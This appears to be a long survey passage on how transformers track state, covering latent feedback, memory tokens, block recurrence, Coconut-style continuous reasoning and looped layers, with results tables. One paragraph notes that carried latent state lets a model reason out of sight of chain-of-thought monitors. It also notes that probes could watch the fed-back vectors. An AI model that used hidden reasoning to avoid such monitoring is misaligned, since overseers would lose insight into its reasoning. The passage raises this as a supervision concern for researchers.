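An ambiguous word is a better test of whether a model computes something and then fails to use it, because the text determines the word's meaning. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) is the Gemma 2 study behind the example of Fred driving to the bank with his fishing pole. It describes answering a question about such a word as a race, in which the column at "bank" must compute the meaning before the columns at the question read from it.

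A typical test text was "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", followed by "Is it a geographical feature?" or "Is it a financial institution?" The model had to answer both questions correctly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Other texts described a country renaming its capital, or indicated whether a soldier was a man or a woman. The model did well on short texts, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

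They then looked for the layer after which information from earlier text no longer reaches the question. The model's final answer could be read from the last token starting around layer 20 of 42. Blocking attention to the clue about the fishing rod lowered accuracy only in roughly the first half of the layers, and blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised accuracy in those same layers. A meaning that the model resolves after those layers is too late to affect the answer.

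To find out when the meaning settles, they copied the vector at "bank" into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe it. With the unrelated sentences present, the right meaning appeared at deeper layers. When the model went on to answer wrongly, the right meaning was less likely to appear at all.

The strongest evidence comes from patching. Copying the vector for "bank" from a text without the unrelated sentences improved the answers, as did copying it from a late layer to an earlier layer of the same text. The second method also sends the vector through some layers twice, so the extra processing might have helped, but holding the copied vector fixed through those layers gave similar results. Random changes to the vector helped much less. The scoring was generous, because a pair of questions counted as correct if any combination of layers worked. The experiment therefore shows that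 a useful meaning was often available too late, but not that a single edit would reliably correct the model.

These results also show that the model bases its answer partly on an interpretation formed at an earlier position, if that interpretation is ready in time, and not only on the original clue. This resembles incremental tracking more than recomputation does, although the meaning of one word is only a small part of a complete state.

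Mozer and colleagues say that newer models are much less susceptible to this error. In their example, from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash first advised Fred on footwear for a river bank and then said he would probably find a cash machine there.

### Three kinds of continuity

"Continuity" from one token to the next can mean at least three things:

- *Stored activations persist.* This is true of every transformer that can still attend to its earlier text, but it can't preserve a secret that the text doesn't contain.
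- *A representation is updated.* The model computes a new state from an old one. The evidence for this in transformers is partial, such as the swap stories in which Gemma 4 carried forward some of the effect of an earlier swap.
- *A commitment is kept.* A choice that the text left open continues to constrain later answers. In these experiments, models did this reliably only when the choice was in text that they could still read, and not always then.

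Philosophical arguments about whether a chatbot persists through a conversation rely on different kinds of state. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) appeals to stored activations, arguing that attention sustains "rich quasi-psychological connections" between tokens. When a conversation moves to another server, rebuilding the cache restores internal states that follow from the text, such as a plan to use the word "rabbit", but not a freely chosen secret.

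*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) emphasises that agents lack a dedicated, continuously updated state, and argues that an agent's identity has to be reconstructed from the text in its context and from external memory. *Position* (2025) discusses commitments, which a model won't recall from an earlier exchange unless someone puts them back into its context. This applies to separate exchanges, so it doesn't rule out continuity within a single conversation.

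The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes a disagreement between the philosophers Chalmers and Birch. Chalmers holds that a conversation partner can persist across different computers if the earlier conversation is passed along and the persona stays consistent enough. Birch rejects this view. Chalmers's conditions don't require the model to remember a choice it hasn't written down, so failures at Hangman aren't direct evidence against his view.

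Shanahan and colleagues base their argument on the model's lack of commitment. They compare a chatbot's character to the secret object in twenty questions, because the model never settles on one character but maintains a range that fits the conversation. The comparison works best for the models they had in mind, which had been trained only to predict text. Later training and hidden instructions can strongly favour one character, so a chatbot may play the same character each time without having chosen it in that conversation.

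## Models that feed late-layer activations to the next token

In an ordinary transformer, a chain of state updates takes at least one layer per update, so a long enough chain runs out of layers. Mozer and colleagues conclude that a model needs recurrent connections to follow a changing situation indefinitely. In 2026 several research groups built language models with such connections. The simplest add the top-layer vector at one token position to the input at the next position.

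### Kinds of recurrence

Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by whether the recurrence runs through the layers, along the sequence, or both, and by how many tokens the model processes per recurrent step.

| Recurrence runs through | Several tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Looped transformers | Models that rerun all earlier columns with each new token | No known example |
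| Sequence | Models that pass memory between blocks of text | Linear recurrences such as Mamba | Linear recurrences with several updates per token |
| Both | Models that pass memory from the top of one segment to the bottom of the next | The models in this section | Models that reason in vectors between tokens |

Looping adds depth but doesn't remove the limit. All positions still move up through the repeated layers together, so each new state still has to be computed at a greater depth than the last. Connecting a deep layer at one position to a shallow layer at the next removes the limit.

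Mozer and colleagues argue that a model that can track arbitrary kinds of state indefinitely cannot be trained on all positions at once. Some kinds of state, however, can be tracked by models that train in parallel. For example, Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues uses linear updates that can follow swaps of five objects and still allow parallel training. The classification includes linear recurrences of this type, even though it defines a recurrent step as one that prevents parallel training.

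Ordinary transformers do so well without recurrence partly because they can often look back at earlier tokens instead of tracking state. In the 1990s, researchers tested recurrent networks on the latch problem, which requires remembering one early bit over a long gap. Its difficulty was a large part of the motivation for the LSTM, but a transformer can attend to the early token. Another reason is that states often consist of separate parts. If a story has 40 changes spread evenly over 20 objects, and no object's location depends on another's, the longest chain of dependent updates has length two. Shuffles are harder because each swap connects the histories of two objects.

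### The Feedback Transformer

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, built an early model of this kind, the Feedback Transformer. At each position, it combines the vectors from all layers into one memory vector:

$$m_t = \sum_{l=0}^{L} \alpha_l\, h_t^{(l)}.$$

The weights $\alpha_l$ are learned, sum to 1 and are the same at every position. At later positions, every layer attends to these memory vectors instead of the previous layer's outputs. This lets the first layer at position $t$ use what the top layer computed at position $t-1$, so the model can update a state once per token for as long as the text continues.

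Fan and colleagues tested this on two tasks with sequences of 100 steps. In the first, an agent moves forward or turns left or right on a small grid, and the model has to give its position. In the second, the model follows a program that sets variables, adds or subtracts 1, and includes conditions such as "if x is 4, add 1 to y". The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Transformer | Transformer with twice the layers | LSTM | Feedback Transformer |
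|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid walk | 68 | – | – | 100 |
| Program with 3 variables | 33.7 | 47.4 | 82.8 | 99.1 |
| Program with 5 variables | 37.5 | 29.1 | 32.1 | 92.6 |

Fan and colleagues say that a model can't process the program's statements in parallel, because each condition depends on the current values. This claim is too strong, since a model could combine 100 statements pairwise in about seven rounds. But the summary of each combined block would have to give the result for every possible starting state. For three variables with ten possible values each, that would be 1,000 starting states, whereas a running state only needs to hold the three current values.

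Training is slow because the first layer at position 1,000 can't start until the top layer at position 999 has finished. Fan and colleagues reduced the slowdown by using one set of keys and values for all layers, which saves memory and allows larger batches, but the model still has to process positions in order. Generation is no slower, because it already produces one token at a time.

### Training with a few parallel passes

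Most of the 2026 models avoid this delay by approximating the recurrence during training. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, use the simplest update. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $z_t$ for the top-layer vector at that position. The input to the first layer is

$$u_t = e_t + W\,\mathrm{norm}(z_{t-1}),$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size. This is called latent feedback.

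In training, the whole text is available in advance, so the software can run it through the model several times. The first pass is an ordinary one without feedback. In each later pass $p$, every position uses the top-layer vector that the previous pass produced one place to the left:

$$u_t^{[p]} = e_t + W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(z_{t-1}^{[p-1]}\big).$$

Each pass covers all positions at once, but the feedback moves only one position per pass. The vector that position 5 produces in the first pass enters position 6 in the second, and its effect enters position 7 in the third. So $k$ passes train the model to use feedback over $k-1$ steps. After $k$ passes, the activations at the first $k$ positions are exactly what token-by-token processing would give, and the rest are approximations.

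Parity shows the problem with this. Suppose a model reads 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, flips the fed-back bit at every 1, and gets no information about earlier bits from attention. After three passes, position 8 has the parity of only the last three bits, 0 1 1, which is even, although the parity of the whole string is odd. Position 8 would need eight passes to include every bit. The same rule would work if the model processed one token at a time, but training with three passes would hardly reward it on long strings.

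Real models also use attention in every pass, so information can still travel any distance. With $L$ layers, $k$ passes give the model about $kL$ layers of depth, much as looping does. The model could use this depth to compose updates in parallel instead of applying one per token.

### Five designs

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, also feed back the top-layer vector, but use the token embedding only to adjust its strength:

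$$u_t = W_H z_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W_G e_t).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors component by component. Wang and colleagues chose this form because a model that adds the two vectors might learn to ignore the feedback, although a small experiment showed no sign of this.

LIFT, the model in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, feeds back its predicted probabilities for the 1,024 most likely next tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the one token the model outputs. For most of training, another language model (the teacher) supplies the probabilities in advance, so a single parallel pass is enough. In the last 10% of training, LIFT uses its own probabilities.

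Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed Attention Latent Feedback, in which both stages of every layer read from the previous position. Each stage takes a weighted mixture of that position's outputs at its own depth and above, and the weights depend on those outputs. The model also adds the top-layer vector to the input.

*The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) adds feedback to a finished model by giving each position a second residual stream, which starts from the final value of the second stream at the previous position. Every stage reads a weighted sum of the two streams and writes to both. The weights for reading the second stream start at zero, so the modified model is at first identical to the original. The method adds 2,752 parameters to a model with 4.2 billion.

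T²MLR, from Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T²MLR*, feeds the vector from a middle layer to an earlier layer at the next position.

The training costs in the table are per token and relative to an ordinary transformer. The figure for T²MLR comes from the LIFT study.

| Design | What it feeds back | Where it enters | Passes in training | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | Top-layer vector | Input | One for the first 75%, then two or three | 1.3 to 1.5 times in the larger runs |
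| LIFT | Predicted next-token probabilities | Input | One with the teacher's states, then two or three | About 1.4 times |
| Attention Latent Feedback | Outputs at the same depth and deeper | Both stages of every layer, and the input | One for the first 75%, then two | 1.25 times |
| Temporal Residual | Second residual stream | Both stages of every layer | Six, with gradients through the last two | 2.9 times |
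| T²MLR | Middle-layer vector | An earlier layer | 16 rounds of refinement, with gradients through four | About 2.3 times |

Feedback adds less overhead during generation. It slowed the Full-bandwidth Transformer by 2.3% in one test and adds at most about 8% overhead for T²MLR. The current version of the Temporal Residual runs at 66% to 86% of the original speed.

The top layer doesn't seem to be the best source of feedback. In two of Xiong and colleagues' models, feedback to the input worked best from the seventh of eight layers and the eighth of ten. The Temporal Residual can learn which layers to use, and in its 32-layer model almost all of the carried information came from below layer 20. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the top layer is specialised for predicting the next token, which the next position receives as input anyway.

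### Better language models for the same data

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions. After 400 billion tokens, their most heavily trained Full-bandwidth Transformer solved 73.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. An ordinary transformer solved 68.4% after the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. On HumanEval, a coding test, the ordinary transformer trained on a trillion tokens scored slightly higher than the Full-bandwidth Transformer, at 50.0% to 48.8%.

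Attention Latent Feedback did better than the Full-bandwidth Transformer when Xiong and colleagues trained both. Their largest ordinary model averaged 45.1% on 17 tests, compared with 46.3% for the version with Full-bandwidth feedback and 47.0% for the version with Attention Latent Feedback.

The advantage shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when the ordinary model gets the same training compute. The LIFT study compared models with about 135 million parameters by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. At equal compute, the ordinary transformer scored 18.02, LIFT 18.04, a re-created Full-bandwidth Transformer 18.58, and T²MLR 19.92. At 1 billion parameters, LIFT did better than an ordinary transformer with the same compute, scoring 18.81 to its 19.17.

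Huang and colleagues found that whether feedback saves compute depends on how much text is available. When they allowed enough compute to train an ordinary model on its data twice, feedback saved 44% to 48% of the compute with 400 unique training tokens per parameter, but required 8% more with 12.5. They also estimate that a larger ordinary transformer would make better use of the extra compute, although it would take more compute to run.

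Cai and colleagues added the Temporal Residual to Qwen3.5-4B-Base and trained the modified model on 5 billion tokens. It scored 13 points higher on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than the original model trained on the same data, and its solutions were 9% shorter. It still did better on competition problems when the original model had 1.4 times as much fine-tuning compute.

None of these results shows that the models keep a running state. Feedback could improve prediction simply by giving shallow layers a better summary of the recent text. Many of the models also don't use feedback while they process a prompt. In its fastest mode, the Full-bandwidth Transformer processes the prompt in one ordinary pass and starts the feedback only when it generates text, so it processes a story about boxes in the prompt as an ordinary transformer would. A second pass over the prompt adds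 one step of feedback, and further passes didn't improve the fine-tuned model's written answers.

### Tests on permutations

The LIFT study also tests state tracking directly. Two-layer models learned to compose sequences of 1 to 16 permutations from S5, and the study compared different ways of training the feedback.

| Model | Source of the fed-back states in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | Solved lengths up to 6; at chance from 12 |
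| LIFT | The ordinary transformer above | Solved lengths up to 12 and half the sequences at 16; failed on longer ones |
| LIFT trained one position at a time | Itself | Solved all lengths up to 16 |
| LIFT | The model in the row above | Solved all lengths up to 16; 96% at 32 and 65% at 64 |

The last model was right on most sequences four times as long as its longest training sequence. A two-layer transformer can't do this by applying one update per layer or by combining updates in pairs, so the model must have used its fed-back states. This is good evidence of incremental tracking, though the model's accuracy still fell as sequences got longer.

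The model in the second row has the same feedback connection but didn't learn an update that it could repeat indefinitely. Its teacher's states were reliable only near the start of each sequence. The model tracked state well past that point, perhaps by learning to apply several permutations to a correct earlier state. Whether a model with this connection learns incremental tracking therefore depends on its training.

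Cai and colleagues tested T²MLR on a harder version of the task. Each sequence starts with a dictionary that assigns a random four-character string to each of the 120 arrangements. After every permutation, the model has to give both the current arrangement and its string, so it needs to track the state and look up the matching entry. The training sequences had up to 32 permutations. A four-layer T²MLR solved nearly all sequences of these lengths, while an ordinary transformer and an LSTM failed to learn the task even with more than twice as many training steps. Beyond 32 permutations, T²MLR's accuracy fell, though it still got some individual tokens right.

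Pairwise combination in four layers covers at most 16 permutations, so T²MLR evidently benefits from the feedback. But if it used the study's usual 16 rounds of refinement here, it had more than 60 layers of depth during training, enough to combine far more than 32 permutations in pairs. Success at these lengths therefore doesn't show that it updates the state one permutation at a time. Researchers could settle this by patching the fed-back vector at one position and checking the later arrangements, much as Zhang and Li did with recurrent networks.

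Wang and colleagues used probes to examine their model's activations. In two tasks, the text set a value or a pair of counters, continued with irrelevant lines, and ended with a colon. With one step of feedback, a probe at the input to the first layer read the answer with 99.6% accuracy in one task and 100% in the other, while a probe on the ordinary input performed near chance. The gap is not very surprising, because the ordinary input at that point contains only the colon. In a third task, the text repeatedly overwrote eight binary variables and then asked about one of them. One step of feedback helped less when there were more overwrites, and feedback throughout the text worked best. But a model can answer the question by looking up the variable's latest value, so the task doesn't require a running state.

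### Why three passes are nearly enough

Rebuilding a model's states in parallel can measure how much long chains of feedback matter on ordinary text. If the states depended on hundreds of feedback steps that attention couldn't replace, a few parallel passes would rebuild them incorrectly. Wang and colleagues took four mathematics solutions, averaging 420 tokens, that their model had generated one token at a time. They rebuilt the key-value cache from the text and compared it with the original.

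After three passes, the keys and values differed from the originals by about 1.2%, and the model's top choice for the next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Even with the exact fed-back vectors from the original run, rounding left a difference of about 1%. So two steps of feedback, plus ordinary attention, could rebuild almost everything the feedback contributed on these texts.

Four texts are a small sample, and they may be a poor test of long chains because the model had written out its reasoning and could read the intermediate results from the text. But results from other models are similar. The Temporal Residual's average prediction error changed by only 0.0001 between three and eight passes, and Huang and colleagues report that two or three passes come close to the final result. A few tokens could still depend on a long chain without changing the average much, but most evidently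 don't.

Training probably contributes to the fast convergence. Wang and colleagues score the predictions from every pass, which favours states that are already useful after two or three passes. The parity rule, which needs a pass for every bit, would do badly under such training. Wang and colleagues say the exact reason for the convergence is unclear.

A model that works well with a few passes can fail when it generates text and the feedback continues for hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with one and two passes became unstable when they ran more. Using three passes for 3% of training batches kept it stable for 1,000 passes, but the same method failed when they trained on twice as many tokens. Cai and colleagues found that two-pass training with the Temporal Residual produced the lowest prediction error when measured with two passes, but the model was no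 more accurate than one without feedback when it generated text normally. A model must be stable to maintain a long-running state, but it can be stable without carrying any information for long.

### Old states remain in the cache

A recurrent network overwrites its state at every step. These models add a fed-back vector but also keep the key-value cache, so every earlier state remains readable, as Wang and colleagues point out. A model can therefore recover a fact that the latest vector has lost, but outdated values can also interfere with current ones, as they do when an ordinary model reads a text that keeps changing a variable. The model can also still recompute a state from the original tokens, so a feedback connection doesn't show whether it tracks state incrementally or recomputes it.

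Feedback also does not let a model keep a freely chosen secret in a game such as Hangman, because the model computes the fed-back vector deterministically from the text.

### Reasoning through filler tokens

The clearest sign that a language model can use feedback for longer calculations comes from an experiment with meaningless filler tokens. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the Temporal Residual on solutions in which fillers replaced 25% to 90% of the reasoning. They then gave it new problems, each followed by fillers, and made it answer right after them. The fillers add no information, so any improvement over answering without them must come from computation at their positions.

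On GSM8K, the model's accuracy rose from 21% with no fillers to 40% with about a thousand. The average gain across six sets of problems was 10 points. A model without the second stream lost about two points after the same training. Setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions eliminated the gain, so the gain depends on the information that the second stream carries between tokens.

The comparison also suggests that a linear recurrence isn't enough for a model to use the fillers. Qwen3.5-4B-Base already contains Gated DeltaNet layers, which pass a state from token to token within each layer, yet the version without the second stream couldn't use them. The Temporal Residual seems to help because it carries results from deeper layers back to shallower ones.

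The length of the chains of dependent steps is less clear. Adding up to 16 fillers made no difference, and most of the gain came between 64 and 1,024. This could mean that the model performs a long calculation, with each filler continuing from the last. But more fillers also provide more columns for parallel work, and school mathematics problems usually need only a few dependent steps. Rebuilding the filler positions in three parallel passes would help separate these explanations, because if the model still gave the right answers, it wouldn't need a long chain. The experiment also used only one training run, of a slightly larger version of the Temporal Residual.

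Hidden reasoning of this kind is still much weaker than written reasoning. Even the version without feedback solves more than 90% of GSM8K when it writes out its reasoning. But hidden reasoning could make models harder to supervise. Some methods for detecting bad behaviour rely on reading a model's chain of thought, and Cai and colleagues note that a model with a carried state can learn to do part of its reasoning without writing it out. Wang and colleagues suggest training probes to monitor the fed-back vectors directly.

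## Memory passed between segments and reasoning in continuous vectors

Feeding a vector back at every token slows training, but a model can pass its results forward less often, such as once per block of text or several times between reading a question and answering it. A model depends more on what it carries forward when it can access less of the earlier text.

| Design | What moves forward | When | Earlier text that stays readable |
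|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tokens | A few top-layer vectors | After each segment | None |
| Block recurrence | 512 vectors in one layer | After each block of 512 tokens | The last 512 tokens |
| Latent reasoning | The top-layer vector | Several times before the answer | All of it |
| Looped layers | The vector at each position, to the same position | After each pass through the layers | All of it |
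| Persistent state | 64 numbers | After each turn of a conversation | None |

### Caching a segment

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, extended the reach of a transformer without any of these designs. Their model splits a long text into segments and keeps the activations of the previous segment. When it processes segment $\tau$, layer $l$ attends to the list

$$\big[\,\mathrm{SG}(M^{(l-1)}) \circ H_\tau^{(l-1)}\,\big],$$

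where $M^{(l-1)}$ holds the cached vectors, $H_\tau^{(l-1)}$ holds the current ones, and $\circ$ joins the two. SG stands for "stop gradient": training treats the cached vectors as fixed numbers, so it never adjusts how the model processed the earlier segment to make it more useful for this one.

Both superscripts are $l-1$, as in an ordinary transformer, so information still moves up at least one layer whenever it crosses into a new segment. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes this dependency in reverse, as shifting one layer down per segment. With 16 layers and a cache of one 150-token segment, a prediction can draw on at most 16 earlier segments, or about 2,400 tokens. A state that the top layer computes never reaches the bottom layer, so Mozer and colleagues don't count Transformer-XL as recurrent.

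### Memory tokens

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, connect the top of the model to the bottom once per segment:

1. The model places a small set of memory vectors in front of the segment's tokens and a copy of them at the end.
2. The tokens attend to the front set, which contains what earlier segments left there.
3. The end set attends to everything in the segment and collects what the model will need later.
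4. The top-layer vectors of the end set become the memory for the next segment.

The model needs both sets of vectors because of the causal mask. Vectors at the front can't receive information from the tokens after them, and the tokens can't attend to the vectors at the end.

This design lets a model track state incrementally, with one update per segment. If each segment describes ten swaps, the model could combine them in pairs, apply the result to the arrangement in memory, and pass the new arrangement to the next segment. Processing would start again from the first layer for each segment, so the model would not run out of layers however long the text was.

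During training, error signals can flow back through the memory into earlier segments, which teaches the model what to store. Bulatov and colleagues let these signals flow back through up to four earlier segments. This improved predictions considerably, but it used a lot of hardware memory, and training became unstable with larger sets of memory vectors.

The next table shows perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia articles cut into segments of 50 tokens. Transformer-XL caches vectors in all 16 layers.

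| Model | Vectors carried | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 39.05 |
| Transformer-XL | 160 | 28.98 |
| Recurrent Memory Transformer | 1 | 28.71 |
| Transformer-XL | 800 | 26.54 |
| Recurrent Memory Transformer | 10 | 26.37 |

The Recurrent Memory Transformer replaces earlier segments with memory, so if it succeeds at a task that depends on those segments, it must be using the memory. When the source and copy totalled 360 tokens, split into nine segments, it still copied sequences perfectly, while Transformer-XL had fallen to the level of a model without memory. Attention maps show the Recurrent Memory Transformer writing tokens into memory, reading them back, and copying old memory into new memory so that it lasts longer.

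But copying, reversing and looking up a sequence only require the model to store facts, not change them, so these tasks don't show that it would track a shuffle. The storage is also limited. With 60 memory vectors and segments of 120 tokens, copying got gradually worse beyond a total length of 720, and the model can't reread what the memory has lost.

### Block recurrence

Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, made a single layer recurrent. The tenth layer of their 12-layer model keeps 512 state vectors. For each block of 512 tokens, the tokens in that layer attend to the states as well as to nearby tokens, and the states attend to one another and to the tokens. A gate then mixes the result, $z_b$, into the old states, $c_b$:

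$$c_{b+1} = g \odot c_b + (1-g) \odot z_b.$$

The new states go to the same layer in the next block, so an update doesn't use up depth. In the simplest version, $g$ is constant after training, which makes the state a moving average. If $g$ is 0.9, a block's contribution shrinks to 12% after 20 blocks, or about 10,000 tokens, unless later updates renew it.

Training processes 4,096 tokens at a time, so error signals can cross up to eight blocks. The state carries over to the next 4,096 tokens, but the error signals do not. The recurrent layer takes about as much compute as an ordinary thirteenth layer and improves prediction more. On mathematics papers, the recurrent model's prediction error was 1.24 bits per token, compared with 1.42 for the 13-layer model. On books the gain was smaller, from 3.58 to 3.53.

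To find out what the states contain, Hutchins and colleagues picked the four words in each of five books where recurrence helped most. Seventeen of the 20 were proper names, and 19 did not appear in the attention window. When they cleared the states after every 4,096 tokens, the model lost names and chapter titles from further back. With the states intact, it could recall a book's title and author more than 60,000 tokens later.

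The states supplement the text inside the window and replace the text outside it. The model clearly uses them, but seems to use them as a list of names rather than as a state that it keeps up to date. The constant gate generally worked better than one that could forget selectively, and removing the recurrent layer's feedforward network made little difference. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that the layer does little complex reasoning. They also found that a model can learn to ignore its states completely during training, and that it doesn't recover when this happens.

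*Block-State Transformers* (2023) replaces the recurrent update with a state-space model so that all blocks can train in parallel. This may reduce the model's expressive power, because the common linear recurrences have the same theoretical limits as an ordinary transformer.

### Coconut

Memory tokens and block recurrence carry results forward while the model reads. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which carries results forward after the model has read the question and before it answers. The model uses its top-layer vector at one position as the input at the next, in place of a word's embedding. After a fixed number of these steps, it goes back to producing words. The vectors replace only the written reasoning, and the model can still attend to the question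 throughout.

The model learns this in stages. One arithmetic problem asks how long Carmen needs for three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. With two vectors per reasoning step, the training text after the question changes like this:

| Stage | Text after the question |
|---|---|
| Start | 10 × 3 = 30; 5 × 8 = 40; 30 + 40 = 70; answer 70 |
| 1 | 2 vectors; 5 × 8 = 40; 30 + 40 = 70; answer 70 |
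| 2 | 4 vectors; 30 + 40 = 70; answer 70 |
| 3 | 6 vectors; answer 70 |

Training scores only the words after the vectors, so the first two vectors don't have to encode "10 × 3 = 30" as long as they help with what follows. Each vector depends on the one before, so six vectors take seven sequential passes through the model.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K and on two logic tasks, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The logic tasks describe invented categories in sentences such as "Every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to work out which category something belongs to. ProsQA has more dead ends. The table shows accuracy in percent.

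| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, fixed pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

Coconut outperformed written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the model searching several paths at once. In one example, the most probable category after one latent step had a probability of 0.33. After two steps, a category on a different branch had a probability of 0.87.

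The paper's own controls make this explanation doubtful. After the same training stages, models with pause tokens or no extra tokens did nearly as well on ProsQA, although they passed no vector from step to step. The 10-point gap on GSM8K is better evidence that feeding vectors back helps.

### Can the latent steps be removed?

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed the latent steps from trained models. They also tested CODI, a related method that trains a model to match the activations of one that writes out its reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

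| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, steps removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On ProsQA, Coconut doesn't need its latent steps. The pause-token model showed the same apparent search pattern, so the pattern can't be evidence that the feedback makes search possible.

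Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K collapsed without latent steps, but a model that always had them at the end of its training may do badly without them because the format is unfamiliar. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, controlled for this by training each model to answer in three ways: immediately, after latent steps, or after written reasoning. On the logic tasks, immediate answers were as accurate as answers after latent steps, to within 0.4 points. On arithmetic, the difference for Coconut was less than a point. Written reasoning was 19 to 29 points better. Training for three formats at once may have weakened the latent one, but the result suggests that much of the collapse came from the unfamiliar format rather than the loss of computation.

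The results for the model with mixed stages give another reason for caution. It did better on GSM8K without its latent steps, but when Aswal and colleagues ran it on one problem with the latent vectors from another, its output moved a long way towards the other problem's answer. Removing the vectors tests whether a model can work without them, but patching is needed to test whether it uses them when they are present.

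Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped latent vectors between questions. On MMLU, the accuracy of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters hardly changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping written reasoning lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. This is a weak test of what latent steps could do, because the models had learned to use them on ProntoQA, where they don't need them.

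Training can make a model rely on its continuous reasoning vectors. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) changed the curriculum so that early stages scored only the next reasoning step and later stages reused earlier data. Adding noise to the vectors then cut accuracy on ProsQA from 93.6% to about 4%. The original Coconut had scored 97.8%, so making the model rely on its vectors didn't improve its accuracy.

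### Do the latent steps form a chain?

When the vectors do matter, they often contain recognisable intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into the words it most resembles. For Carmen's puzzles, the top words included 30, then 40, then 70. They found a complete correct solution in the vectors for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models solved. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear map can reconstruct the written steps from the vectors, and that shifting the vectors in directions found with probes improves the answers.

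However, intermediate results can be readable in a model's activations without feedback. In Aswal and colleagues' tests, the pause-token model's activations matched intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. That model processes all its positions in parallel, so it can't have computed those results by passing a finished vector from one step to the next.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether reasoning steps form a chain by setting one latent vector to zero and measuring how the answer's probability changed at each later step. In written reasoning, most of the influence went from each step to the next. In Coconut and CODI, influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early step to the last. This doesn't look like a state that the model updates one step at a time. The measure could miss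 some chains, though, because a vector can change the next one without changing the probability of the final answer at that step.

Arithmetic also requires few sequential steps. The model can compute Carmen's 30 and 40 independently, then attend to the positions that hold them to compute the 70, without maintaining a running state. If Coconut extended a calculation with each new vector, more vectors should allow longer calculations. But in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), accuracy on arithmetic was 32.65% with six latent steps, 33.48% with nine and 31.29% with twelve.

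A shuffle would be a better test, because each arrangement depends on the one before. A researcher could give the model a list of swaps, replace the vector at one latent step with the vector for a different arrangement, and check whether the later vectors encode the arrangements that the remaining swaps would produce from the new arrangement.

### Looped layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, using each position's output vector from one pass as its input to the next, and all the text stays readable. Looping four layers eight times gives 32 layers of depth with the parameters of four.

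The top layer's output returns to the first layer here, but only at the same position. All positions go through each loop together, so position 10 can't start from a finished state at position 9, and a chain can contain at most 32 updates in this example.

The same is true when the model generates text one token at a time. Position 9 finishes all its loops before position 10 begins, but position 10 still attends to position 9's loop-1 vectors during its own loop 1, because the model learned to do so in training.

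A program could run more loops for longer texts. But suppose a single looped layer tracks the parity of 1,000 bits with a running bit. Each loop processes all 1,000 positions and completes the state at only one more of them, so the model does about a million position updates, compared with a thousand for a recurrent network. Combining the bits in pairs, and then the results in pairs, takes only about ten loops, so looping suits parallel composition much better than incremental tracking.

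There is good evidence that looped models use their extra passes. In the looped models discussed earlier, freezing the state as soon as a probe could read the answer made later computation fail, so the later loops were still necessary. Mozer and colleagues note that looping can even improve some trained models without further training, which suggests that layers at different depths store information in similar formats.

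*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) adds memory tokens to a looped model, giving it more working space. The tokens resemble those of the Recurrent Memory Transformer, but they last only from loop to loop within one pass over the text and are not passed to the next segment.

### A state that persists between turns

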